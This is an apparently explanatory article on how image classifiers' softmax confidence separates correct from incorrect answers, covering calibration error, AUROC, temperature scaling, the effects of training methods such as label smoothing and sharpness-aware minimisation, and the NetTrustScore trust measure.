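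The reverse can happen when someone corrects a classifier's calibration. Histogram binning, one correction method, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, normally measured on validation images. If the accuracies are instead measured on the ten photographs themselves, using the five bins above, the six highest confidences become 0.83 and the other four become 0.50.

| | Before binning | After binning |
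|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 86% | 69% |

The AUROC falls because binning creates ties. Before binning, the wrong answer on photograph 6 had lower confidence than five correct answers, and now it has the same confidence as those five. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning also lowered AUROC on real test sets, and that better calibration did not, in general, lead to better AUROC. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, had the best AUROC of the methods compared.

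### What the two averages reveal about overconfidence

Although C1 and C0 don't determine the ECE, together with accuracy they do give a lower limit for it. Rearranging the formula for mean confidence gives:

(1 − a)·C0 − a·(1 − C1) = m − a

The first term is the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers, averaged over all images. The second is how far its confidence in correct answers falls below 1, also averaged over all images. If the first is larger, the classifier is overconfident on average.

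High confidence on incorrect answers therefore does not show that a classifier is overconfident overall. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network for handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.69% and a C0 of 86%. If its confidence on correct answers was 98.5%, the two terms are both about 0.0145 and cancel out. Errors are so rare that a small shortfall in confidence on correct answers balances the excess on incorrect ones.

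The size of m − a can't exceed the ECE, because m − a is the weighted sum of the signed differences between confidence and accuracy in each bin, while the ECE is the weighted sum of their absolute values. In the ten-image example, every bin is overconfident, so the two numbers are equal. Model B has a mean confidence of 0.48 and an accuracy of 0.40, so m − a is only 0.08. Its ECE is 0.40 because its wrong answers are overconfident and its right answers are underconfident, and these errors mostly cancel in m − a but add up in the ECE.

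For Wong and colleagues' four ImageNet networks, this gives minimum ECEs of 0.079 for MobileNet-V1, 0.064 for ShuffleNet-V2, 0.048 for MobileNet-V2 and 0.052 for ResNet-50. On average, all four were overconfident on those photographs. ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 were overconfident by nearly the same amount, so average overconfidence alone probably doesn't explain why ResNet-50 had the narrower gap.

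Some researchers use "calibration" for something closer to the gap. In *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from the standard definition and note that a test set rarely contains two images with exactly the same confidence. They therefore replace the accuracy at each confidence level with the correctness of a single image. They conclude that minimising the resulting error means making confidence as high as possible on correct answers and as low as possible on incorrect ones.

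That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from calibration. In part of their analysis, Liu and colleagues use absolute differences, so the error they minimise is (1 − a)·C0 + a·(1 − C1), the sum of the two terms whose difference is m − a. Model A would have an error of 0.095. Giving every answer a confidence of 1 would reduce the error to 0.05, but the model would no longer be calibrated. Squared differences avoid this problem because the error is then the Brier score, which is lowest on average when confidence matches the true probability of being right.

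The paper's practical method also goes beyond ordinary calibration by choosing a separate temperature for each image, based on the network's outputs on altered copies of it, such as a rotated or greyscale version. In one example, a network misclassified a photograph of a cat with a confidence of 0.455. A correction trained with cross-entropy raised that to 0.538, while the paper's method lowered it to 0.292. Because the temperature varies by image, the method can change the ranking much more than a single temperature can.

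### How temperature changes the gap

Even one temperature for all images changes the gap, and with two classes it does so without affecting the ranking at all. In that case the confidence depends only on the logit margin, the difference between the larger and the smaller logit:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / T))

Suppose a two-class network gives two correct answers, with margins of 4 and 2, and one wrong answer with a margin of 1.

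| Temperature | Correct, margin 4 | Correct, margin 2 | Wrong, margin 1 | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.200 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.562 | 0.115 | 100% |

The gap is small at low temperatures, where all three confidences are close to 1, and at high temperatures, where they approach the minimum of 0.5. It is widest, at 0.206, when the temperature is about 1.25. For any number of classes, the gap approaches zero at both temperature extremes, provided that each image has a single largest logit.

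The temperature that corrects overconfidence does not always give the widest gap. The network in this example gets two out of three answers right, but its mean confidence at T = 1 is 0.865. Raising the temperature to about 3.25 lowers the mean to 0.667, which matches its accuracy, but also narrows the gap from 0.200 to 0.135.

Two networks with identical answers and confidence rankings could have very different gaps just because one has larger logits. For a user who will accept the most confident answers and check the rest, only the ranking matters, so the difference between the gaps would be irrelevant.

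### Why temperature can reorder answers

With three or more classes, a change in temperature can also change which of two answers has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot write softmax confidence in a form that shows why:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T))

The sum runs over all the classes except the predicted one, and rⱼ is the probability of class j divided by that of the predicted class, both at T = 1. With two classes there is only one ratio, so the answer with the smaller ratio has higher confidence at every temperature. With more classes, one answer may have a single alternative that is almost as probable as the predicted class, and another may have several less probable alternatives. Raising the temperature increases the weight of the less probable alternatives.

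*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. At T = 1, the network's probabilities for image A are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, so the predicted class has one close rival. For image B, they are 0.40 for the predicted class and 0.20 for each of the others. Image C is in between, with 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06. The paper gives the confidences at three temperatures, and the row for 0.1 uses the same formula.

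| Temperature | Image A | Image B | Image C | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.5% | 99.7% | 89.6% | B, C, A |
| 0.3 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 57.5% | B, A, C |
| 1 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 38.0% | A, B, C |
| 3 | 32.8% | 29.6% | 29.9% | A, C, B |

If the answers for A and C were right and the answer for B was wrong, the AUROC would be 50% at T = 1, 100% at T = 3, and 0% at both lower temperatures.

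At very low temperatures, only the closest competing class affects the order, so it approaches the order of the logit margins, which are largest for image B and smallest for image A. At very high temperatures, every class matters and the order approaches that of the largest logit minus the average of all the logits, which puts A first and B last. Cattelan and Silva point out that ranking by the logit margin itself gives the same order at every temperature.

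A large change in temperature can cause many swaps, because two answers trade places in the ranking if they have equal confidence at a single temperature between 1 and the new one. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps should be rare, since two answers have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures and only when their logits are finely balanced, but this probably understates the effect.

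One experiment did find a substantial effect. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), raising the temperature of networks trained with cross-entropy to about 15 lowered their average AUROC from 84.1% to 78.9%. Most of the drop came between temperatures of 1 and 10, after which the AUROC levelled off, as expected if the ranking was settling into its high-temperature limit.

### Does temperature scaling improve ranking?

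A temperature of 15 is extreme. Ordinary temperature scaling uses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation images, and studies disagree about whether this improves the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues tested four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they chose the temperature using a held-out 10% of the training images, the AUROC became slightly worse. They then chose it using the test images themselves, which should give the most favourable result possible, and the improvement was negligible.

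Galil and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion on ImageNet. They chose each network's temperature on 5,000 images and measured the effect on another 45,000. Temperature scaling usually improved AUROC, often by a lot, but it made some networks worse. The networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those above 1 were more likely to get worse. This pattern did not hold for ECE. Temperature scaling occasionally increased ECE, because it minimises cross-entropy rather than ECE.

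The fitted temperature partly reconciles the two studies. Zhu and colleagues describe their networks as overconfident, and their 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and 15.7% on CIFAR-100. Correcting overconfidence normally takes a temperature above 1, so a slight loss in AUROC fits the ImageNet pattern.

The limits described above may explain the pattern. A temperature above 1 moves the order towards one based on the average of all the logits, and on ImageNet that average includes hundreds of classes that have nothing to do with the photograph. A temperature below 1 moves the order towards the logit margin, which excludes those classes. Kalita and Singh (2026) provide some indirect support in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, which compares several scores across 16 combinations of network and dataset. The logit margin had an average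 AUROC of 87.4%, almost the same as softmax confidence at 87.6%, while the largest logit alone had 80.4%. The paper does not subtract the average logit from the largest, so the last score is not quite the high-temperature limit.

But the fitted temperature can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test images and were free to choose one below 1, yet what they describe as the best temperature for detecting errors barely helped. So lowering the temperature doesn't improve the ranking of every network. A fitted temperature below 1 may instead be a sign that the network was underconfident to begin with, perhaps because of training methods such as label smoothing or mixup.

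The number of classes may also matter, since fewer classes leave less room for reordering. Kalita and Singh used datasets with four to ten classes, and temperature scaling changed the average AUROC on each by at most 0.1 percentage points. One of these was a set of retinal scans on which the networks had ECEs of 11% to 14%, so good initial calibration is unlikely to explain the lack of change there. They also state that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by softmax confidence unchanged, which is strictly true only for two classes but was nearly true in these tests.

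Temperature scaling still seems to have little effect on ranking with 100 classes. Rabanser and Papernot, who note the conflict between the two earlier studies, applied it to three networks on CIFAR-100. Calibration improved in all three, but the networks were hardly any better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking much more.

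The number of classes can't explain why some ImageNet networks improved and others got worse, because they all had 1,000 classes. A more direct test would be to train CIFAR-100 networks to be underconfident, with fitted temperatures below 1, and check whether temperature scaling raises their AUROC. Training would be the likelier explanation if it did, and the number of classes if it didn't. To avoid the problem in practice, Cattelan and Silva suggest choosing the temperature that works best for rejecting wrong answers on labelled validation images, instead of the one with the lowest loss.

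## Why wrong answers usually get lower confidence, and how training changes this

Ordinary classifiers usually assign lower confidence to wrong answers than to correct ones, as a side effect of cross-entropy training. Several popular training methods weaken this pattern, including some that improve calibration.

### Close calls

A network with the lowest possible cross-entropy over all images would output the true class probabilities. It would therefore be wrong on 40% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence and 1% of those it gave with 99% confidence, so most of its errors would come from its less confident answers.

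Suppose a network reduces each photograph to a single number. For cats the number has a normal distribution with an average of +1, for dogs the average is −1, and the standard deviation is 1 for both. Cats and dogs are equally common. The network answers "cat" when the number is above zero and "dog" when it is below, so zero is the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal. Cross-entropy is lowest if the difference between the logits is twice the number, which gives these confidences:

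| Distance from the boundary | Difference between logits | Confidence | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The classifier labels a dog as a cat only if the dog's number is more than one standard deviation above the average for dogs, and most dogs that cross this boundary are still close to it. Only 14% of the wrong answers are more than 1 away from the boundary, compared with 59% of the right ones. The average confidence is C1 = 0.87 for right answers and C0 = 0.71 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.16.

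Real networks feed hundreds of such numbers, called features, into the last layer. Pearce and colleagues showed that, for equally common classes, the loss is lowest when the features of each class form a tight cluster and the clusters are evenly spaced and as far apart as possible. The last-layer weights of trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement, though the weights for related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together. An image with the usual features of its class lands far from any boundary and gets high confidence. An image with features of two classes lands between their clusters, where the two logits are close and errors are common.

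The strength of the features also affects confidence. Halving them all has the same effect as doubling the temperature, apart from small constant terms. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features, and an image of a blurred or half-hidden cat probably does too.

Liu and colleagues found that 2% to 8% of ImageNet's validation images got "narrowly wrong" answers, meaning that the true class had more than half the probability of the predicted class. But the network that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on CIFAR-10 had a C0 of 80%, so its typical error was not narrow. At 80% confidence, the true class has at most a quarter of the predicted class's probability.

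### Where confident errors come from

One cause of high confidence on wrong answers is training that continues after the network gets nearly all its training images right. The extra training raises confidence on those images and on new ones, including new images the network gets wrong.

Long training is probably not the only cause of confident errors. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) examined a network trained from scratch on retinal scans. In some of its errors, the network gave the wrong class a confidence between about 0.5 and 0.8 and the true class less than 0.3. This pattern was about as strong on the training scans as on the validation and test scans, whereas overfitting should have made it much weaker on the training scans.

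A network can also be confidently wrong because an image shares misleading features with another class. If most horses in the training set stood on grass, for example, grass behind a cat would count as evidence for "horse". Zhu and colleagues cite such chance associations as a common explanation for confident errors. In one of their examples, a network gave "horse" 94% and "cat" 3% for a picture of a cat. Nearly all the learned features in such an image point to the wrong class, so the image isn't near the boundary.

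Wrong labels create confident errors that no training method can remove. Suppose a network always recognises the object in a photograph, but 2% of the labels are wrong at random. Its best confidence is 98% on every image, because that is how often the label matches its answer. Like the imagined Model A, it would be calibrated but have no gap between its confidence on answers marked right and answers marked wrong, even though it identified every object correctly.

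When a photograph fits several labels, a network could divide its probability between them, which would lower its confidence in any one. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) shows ImageNet photographs of this kind that two versions of ResNet-50 both misclassified. One version ranked these wrong answers among its more confident ones, while the other, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, ranked them lower. So ambiguity can lead to confident errors, but how often it does depends on training.

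### Features that the confidence leaves out

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) argue that softmax confidence misses information because it reduces everything the network has computed to one number. The last layer of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, receives 768 features per image. At any point in this 768-dimensional space, confidence changes fastest in one direction, and a tiny step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves confidence practically unchanged.

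This is true of any smooth score, even one that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, so counting directions can't show that the other 767 contain information about errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the argument is local and that only experiments can determine which directions help.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that an image's features contain some information about errors that softmax confidence lacks, but usually not much. The experiments combined softmax confidence with a measure of how unusual an image's features were for the predicted class, after removing the directions in which features vary most. Across 77 sets of altered or unusual images, this raised the average AUROC from 85.4% to 85.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 83.2% to 84.1% for EfficientNet-B4, an older convolutional network. Much of the features' information about errors was already in the confidence.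 Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images raised the AUROC of the feature score alone by 5.6 points, but that of the combined score by only about 0.2. Neither the feature score nor softmax confidence can detect an error when the image's features are entirely typical of the wrong class.

Confidence may leave out more information in other kinds of model. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studied VGGT, a model that works out how photographs fit together in three dimensions. Among pairs of photographs with similar confidence, VGGT's confidence predicted failures little better than chance, while a small predictor trained on the model's features did better. Confidence was bound to do poorly in this comparison because it varied little within each group of pairs. The predictor's success is more informative, but VGGT's confidence is not a softmax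 probability.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training methods known to improve calibration also help to separate right answers from wrong ones. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with five alternatives:

- **Label smoothing** moves a small share of the target probability from the labelled class to all the classes equally.
- **Mixup** trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.
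- **Focal loss** gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.
- **CS-KD** penalises differences between the outputs for images of the same class.
- **L1** penalises large logits.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained three convolutional networks (a 110-layer ResNet, a WideResNet and a DenseNet) and a newer design called ConvMixer. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, with 10% of those images held out for validation. They trained every combination three times. These are the average AUROCs, in per cent:

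| Network and test set | Cross-entropy | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal | CS-KD | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 90.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| ConvMixer, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
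| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| ConvMixer, CIFAR-100 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.0 |

Ordinary cross-entropy had the highest AUROC in every row, but some of the differences are too small to mean much. For example, focal loss was only 0.06 points lower with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation between runs was about 0.6. Label smoothing lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 6.0 to 8.9 points, which is much too large a drop to be chance.

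Mixup and focal loss also improved calibration on CIFAR-10. Mixup lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet110 from 4.14% to 2.97% and that of DenseNet from 2.96% to 1.39%. Focal loss lowered ResNet110's ECE to 1.60% and DenseNet's to 1.36%.

The effects were smaller on CIFAR-100, and smaller still for mixup on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and with ordinary cross-entropy it had an accuracy of 70.2% and an AUROC of 85.9%. The AUROC was 85.7% with mixup, 85.1% with label smoothing and 84.8% with focal loss. They don't report variation between runs for these figures, so the difference for mixup could easily be due to chance.

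A lower AUROC doesn't always make a network worse to use, because higher accuracy can make up for slightly worse ranking. On CIFAR-100, mixup slightly lowered the AUROC of all four networks. But for three of them, a user who accepted only answers above a confidence threshold would have seen fewer errors, averaged over all possible thresholds.

### How label smoothing makes confidences overlap

With ten classes and a smoothing strength α of 0.1, the target for the labelled class is 0.91 instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is 0.01 instead of 0. In general, the targets are:

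labelled class: 1 − α + α/K

every other class: α/K

The slope of the loss for each logit is the class's probability minus its target, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Suppose the network classifies a training image correctly with 99% confidence. Without smoothing, the slope for the correct class is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so training still raises its logit slightly. With smoothing, the target is 0.91 and the slope is 0.99 − 0.91 = +0.08, so training lowers the logit. Confidence on easy training images therefore settles around 91% instead of approaching 100%.

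Suppose the network misclassifies an image with 87% confidence and gives the labelled class 10%. Without smoothing, the slopes are +0.87 for the wrong class and −0.90 for the labelled one. With smoothing, they are +0.86 and −0.81. Training still corrects the mistake, but less strongly, so smoothing slightly preserves confidence in the wrong answer even though it lowers confidence in correct ones.

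Zhu and colleagues observed the first of these effects on test images. Label smoothing and mixup lowered ResNet110's average confidence on correct answers throughout training, and the confidences of correct and incorrect answers overlapped more. They also report that ECE measured on correct answers alone got worse. This follows from the lower confidence, because when every answer is correct, the accuracy in every bin is 1 and the ECE is 1 − C1.

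Lower confidence on correct answers doesn't explain the worse ranking by itself. If a network matched the smoothed probabilities exactly, each confidence c would become (1 − α)·c + α/K. The answers would stay in the same order, so the AUROC wouldn't change. The gap would shrink by only 10% when α is 0.1.

Xia and colleagues traced the damage to images that the network fits badly. They subtracted the slopes under ordinary cross-entropy from those under label smoothing. For the logit of the predicted class, the difference is:

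extra downward push = α · (probability that the answer is right − 1/K)

Two answers can have the same confidence even though one has a 95% chance of being right and the other has a 30% chance. With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.085 on the first answer's logit and 0.020 on the second's. Because the push is about four times as strong on the answer more likely to be right, the other answer tends to end up with higher confidence. The push is proportional to α, which would explain why stronger smoothing does more harm.

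The formula describes training, but Xia and colleagues also found signs of the effect on test images. In a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, incorrect answers had larger top logits than correct answers with the same confidence, while with ordinary cross-entropy there was little difference. Softmax confidence doesn't capture this difference because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cattelan and Silva had proposed replacing the confidence with the largest logit divided by a measure of the logits' overall size. In the networks trained with label smoothing, this recovered most of the lost ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but it barely changed the ranking in those trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

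*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation by splitting the extra loss from label smoothing into two parts. The first penalises the labelled class's logit for exceeding lower logits. The second, which the paper calls "error amplification", appears only when the network is wrong and pushes the labelled class's logit down relative to those above it. The ordinary part of the loss still pushes that logit up, as in the example above.

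To measure the two parts separately, they trained DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 74.2% with ordinary cross-entropy, 75.9% with label smoothing, 76.0% with only the first part, and 73.6% with only the second. Their replacement, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit whether or not the answer is right, and reached 76.1%. These results support the idea that the second part is harmful, but they only cover accuracy, so they don't establish that MaxSup widens the gap.

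### When AUROC falls late in training

Ranking can get worse even without smoothing. When Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy, its test accuracy kept rising in the last phases of training while its AUROC fell. They call this "reliable overfitting" and report it with other networks and datasets. Stopping earlier would have given a better AUROC but much lower accuracy.

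Part of the fall may occur because an improving network corrects its low-confidence errors first, leaving those that are harder to detect. This can't be the main reason, because Zhu and colleagues found a way to raise accuracy while largely avoiding the fall.

Their remedy was to look for a "flat minimum", a set of weights for which the loss is low and stays low if the weights change slightly. A correct answer with a wide lead over the next class should survive such changes, while one with a narrow lead might not. They therefore expected flat minima to have wider gaps between right and wrong answers, and combined two existing methods of finding them:

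- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** first finds the small change to the weights that would increase the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worst nearby point.
- **Stochastic weight averaging (SWA)** averages the weights from several moments in training and uses the result as the final network.

For ResNet110, the averages over three runs were:

| Training method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
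|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.8% | 4.14% | 85.0% | 15.71% |
| SAM | 93.7% | 1.86% | 86.4% | 10.58% |
| SWA | 93.7% | 1.33% | 86.9% | 5.38% |
| SAM and SWA | 93.8% | 0.50% | 87.2% | 3.41% |

On CIFAR-10, either method alone gave nearly all the improvement in AUROC, and combining them mainly helped calibration. The combination had the highest AUROC for all four networks on both datasets, but not always the lowest ECE. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 6.1% for WideResNet and 6.4% for ConvMixer, better than ordinary cross-entropy but worse than some other methods tested.

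The average confidence gap also widened for all four networks, mostly because confidence on incorrect answers fell. Confidence on correct answers stayed high, whereas label smoothing had lowered it. The network that had called a cat a horse with 94% confidence still called it a horse after the new training, but with 43% confidence, and its confidence in "cat" rose from 3% to 26%.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that flat minima make a network rely less on misleading features, citing theoretical work on the features such networks learn. The cat picture fits this explanation, but one picture isn't enough to tell it apart from a general drop in confidence on hard images.

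### Training on correctness itself

Another approach is to train a network, or a second model attached to it, to recognise errors directly. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) start from the true class probability, the probability the network gives to the labelled class. This equals the softmax confidence when the answer is correct and is always lower than it when the answer is wrong, because the network gave another class a higher probability.

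If the true class probability is above 1/2, no other class can be higher, so the answer must be correct. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must be above 1/K, so the answer must be wrong. In Johnson's three-class example, the cat photograph labelled "car" has a true class probability of 0.13, well below 1/3. Between 1/K and 1/2, the answer can be right or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found that the true class probabilities of right and wrong answers overlapped very little on CIFAR-10.

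A user doesn't know the true class, so the probability the classifier gives it has to be estimated from the image. Corbière and colleagues trained a small extra network, ConfidNet, to predict this probability from the classifier's features, leaving the classifier and its answers unchanged. Over five runs, the average AUROC rose from 91.2% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.9% to 87.2% on CIFAR-100. These gains are much smaller than those from the actual true class probability, which separates correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, because ConfidNet can only estimate that probability.

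Training ConfidNet to label answers right or wrong worked less well, as did training it to rank right answers above wrong ones. A target of 0.45 for a near miss and 0.02 for a complete mistake contains more information than a target of 0 for both, which helps when there are few errors to learn from.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a network with very high training accuracy leaves a second model almost no mistakes to learn from. Correctness ranking loss, an earlier method that they tested, partly avoids this problem by recording how often the network has classified each training image correctly during training. It penalises the network for giving an image higher confidence than one with a better record. An image that the network learned late therefore still counts as hard, even if the network now gets it right. The method raised AUROC for all four networks on both datasets. For ResNet110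 on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 90.8% to 92.9%, still below the 93.8% for flat minima.

Liu and colleagues also trained a second model that chooses a temperature for each image. Their correctness-aware loss rewards high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on incorrect ones. Cross-entropy can reward higher confidence in a wrong answer when the true class is a close second, as in their example of a misclassified cat. Lowering the temperature in such a case moves probability from the remaining classes to both the wrong class and the true one, so the loss falls while confidence in the wrong answer grows.

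They compared several methods on ten networks per dataset. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set with CIFAR-10's classes, and iWildCam consists of photographs of wild animals. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10.1 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted softmax confidence | 86.0% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| Predicted true class probability | 72.2% | 76.1% | 90.5% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 86.7% | 85.1% | 78.7% |
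| Correctness-aware loss | 86.7% | 84.8% | 79.2% |
| Cross-entropy loss, with altered copies | 85.4% | 84.8% | 88.7% |
| Correctness-aware loss, with altered copies | 87.4% | 85.2% | 90.5% |

The correctness-aware loss made little difference by itself. It helped on ImageNet and iWildCam when the second model also received the network's responses to altered copies of the image. A loss can penalize high confidence on errors, but the model still needs information that distinguishes errors from correct answers. On CIFAR-10.1, the altered copies barely helped, and Liu and colleagues report that the networks responded to them too similarly.

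The predicted true class probability did very badly on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.1 and very well on iWildCam. The range from 1/K to 1/2 widens as the number of classes, K, grows. This might have hurt the method on ImageNet, but it is less likely to explain the result on CIFAR-10.1, which has only ten classes. These results and the modest gains that Corbière and colleagues found suggest that the method's performance depends heavily on the data and on how the second model is trained.

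Trained uncertainty models have since been applied to models that match images with text, such as CLIP. In tests on 13 image datasets, *ViLU* (2025) found that methods with a trained uncertainty model detected CLIP's errors better than CLIP's own confidence did. On much larger collections of captioned images, however, a method that predicts the loss from the image alone did no better than CLIP's confidence. Its prediction doesn't take into account the alternative answers, which also affect how likely CLIP is to be wrong.

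### Do the results hold for vision transformers?

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. The evidence that the results carry over to vision transformers is strongest for label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the strength of the smoothing. They avoided mixup and similar methods because these also alter the labels, which would have confounded the comparison.

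One test combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. The table gives the share of wrong answers among the most confident tenth of each network's answers (roughly 9,100 per network), calculated from the published counts.

| Smoothing strength α | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

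Many of the additional errors were on sketches, which neither network had trained on. But the error rate among these answers also rose on the photographs alone with every increase in smoothing, from 1.2% to 3.8% for ResNet-50 and from 1.1% to 3.3% for ViT-S/16. The transformer was less affected overall.

Xia and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation to train ViT-S/16 to a reasonable accuracy, and label smoothing still did damage, so this method doesn't prevent it. It is unclear whether the method improves a transformer's ranking without label smoothing, because Zhu and colleagues tested flat minima on convolutional networks and ConvMixer.

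The evidence on mixup is weaker. Xia and colleagues call its effect on ranking an important subject for future work. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested mixup on networks that recognise actions from video and motion data. It lowered AUROC by 0.3 to 1.4 points on three of four datasets and raised it by 1.2 points on the fourth. Those networks were also convolutional, so the harm may be inconsistent even outside transformers.

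Two transformers with the same design can differ in how well their softmax confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that had the same size and pretraining images but different final training. On ordinary ImageNet validation images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 87.8% for one and 86.5% for the other.

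## Turning confidence into a trust score

Wong and colleagues measured C1 and C0 while trying to quantify how far people should trust a network. Their NetTrustScore combines the two averages with accuracy into one number between 0 and 1. The score is easy to calculate, but exaggerated confidence can raise it.

### Two premises about trust

The argument starts with a thought experiment. An "actor" answers questions, and an "oracle" who knows all the right answers judges how trustworthy the actor is. Wong and colleagues make two assumptions about this judgement:

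- The more confident the actor is in a wrong answer, the less the oracle trusts the actor.
- The less confident the actor is in a right answer, the less the oracle trusts the actor.

They conclude that one can score a network's trustworthiness from its confidence on the test questions it gets right and on those it gets wrong.

Many formulas satisfy both premises, which specify only whether trust should rise or fall. They leave open how fast it should change and how a low-confidence correct answer compares with a low-confidence incorrect one.

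### What the psychology studies found

Wong and colleagues support the premises with three papers co-written by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney. The first, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), is about court testimony, and Jarrett (2007) describes its experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. Students found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one when the witness made no mistake, which fits the second premise. They found the confident witness less credible when the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left a room, which fits the first premise.

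A later paper, *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), shows that people don't always punish misplaced confidence. In the study, 444 people chose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions in photographs of faces. One candidate was confident about a practice round and the other was cautious. Some participants read the candidates' statements about how well they had done, while others saw videos in which only posture and voice conveyed confidence. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

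| How candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one at first | Chose the confident one after seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to "plausible deniability", meaning that a loud voice isn't clearly a claim about the task, so poor results don't contradict it. In another of their experiments, confident body language lost its advantage when it was clearly about the task.

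Softmax confidence is more like the written statement, since it is a number attached to a particular answer. The first premise could carry over to classifiers, but the participants in these studies were all judging people. They may have penalised boasting, for example, while a network's high confidence may only mean that its logits are large. The video group also shows that people sometimes trust those who don't deserve it.

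The third paper fits NetTrustScore least well. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on how well a witness's confidence matched the witness's accuracy, not on either one alone. NetTrustScore can go up when that match gets worse.

### From one answer to a whole network

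Wong and colleagues first define question-answer trust, which scores a single answer with confidence c:

right answer: c^α

wrong answer: (1 − c)^β

The exponents α and β control the reward for confidence in right answers and the penalty for confidence in wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1. In the ten-image example, the correct answer on photograph 1, at 0.99 confidence, gets a trust score of 0.99. The wrong answer on photograph 6, at 0.87 confidence, gets 0.13, and the wrong answer on photograph 10, at 0.44 confidence, gets 0.56.

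The other measures summarise these values:

- **Trust density** is the distribution of question-answer trust for one class, drawn as a smooth curve.
- **Trust spectrum** is the set of average trust values for all the classes.
- **NetTrustScore** is the average of the trust spectrum, weighted by how often each class occurs.

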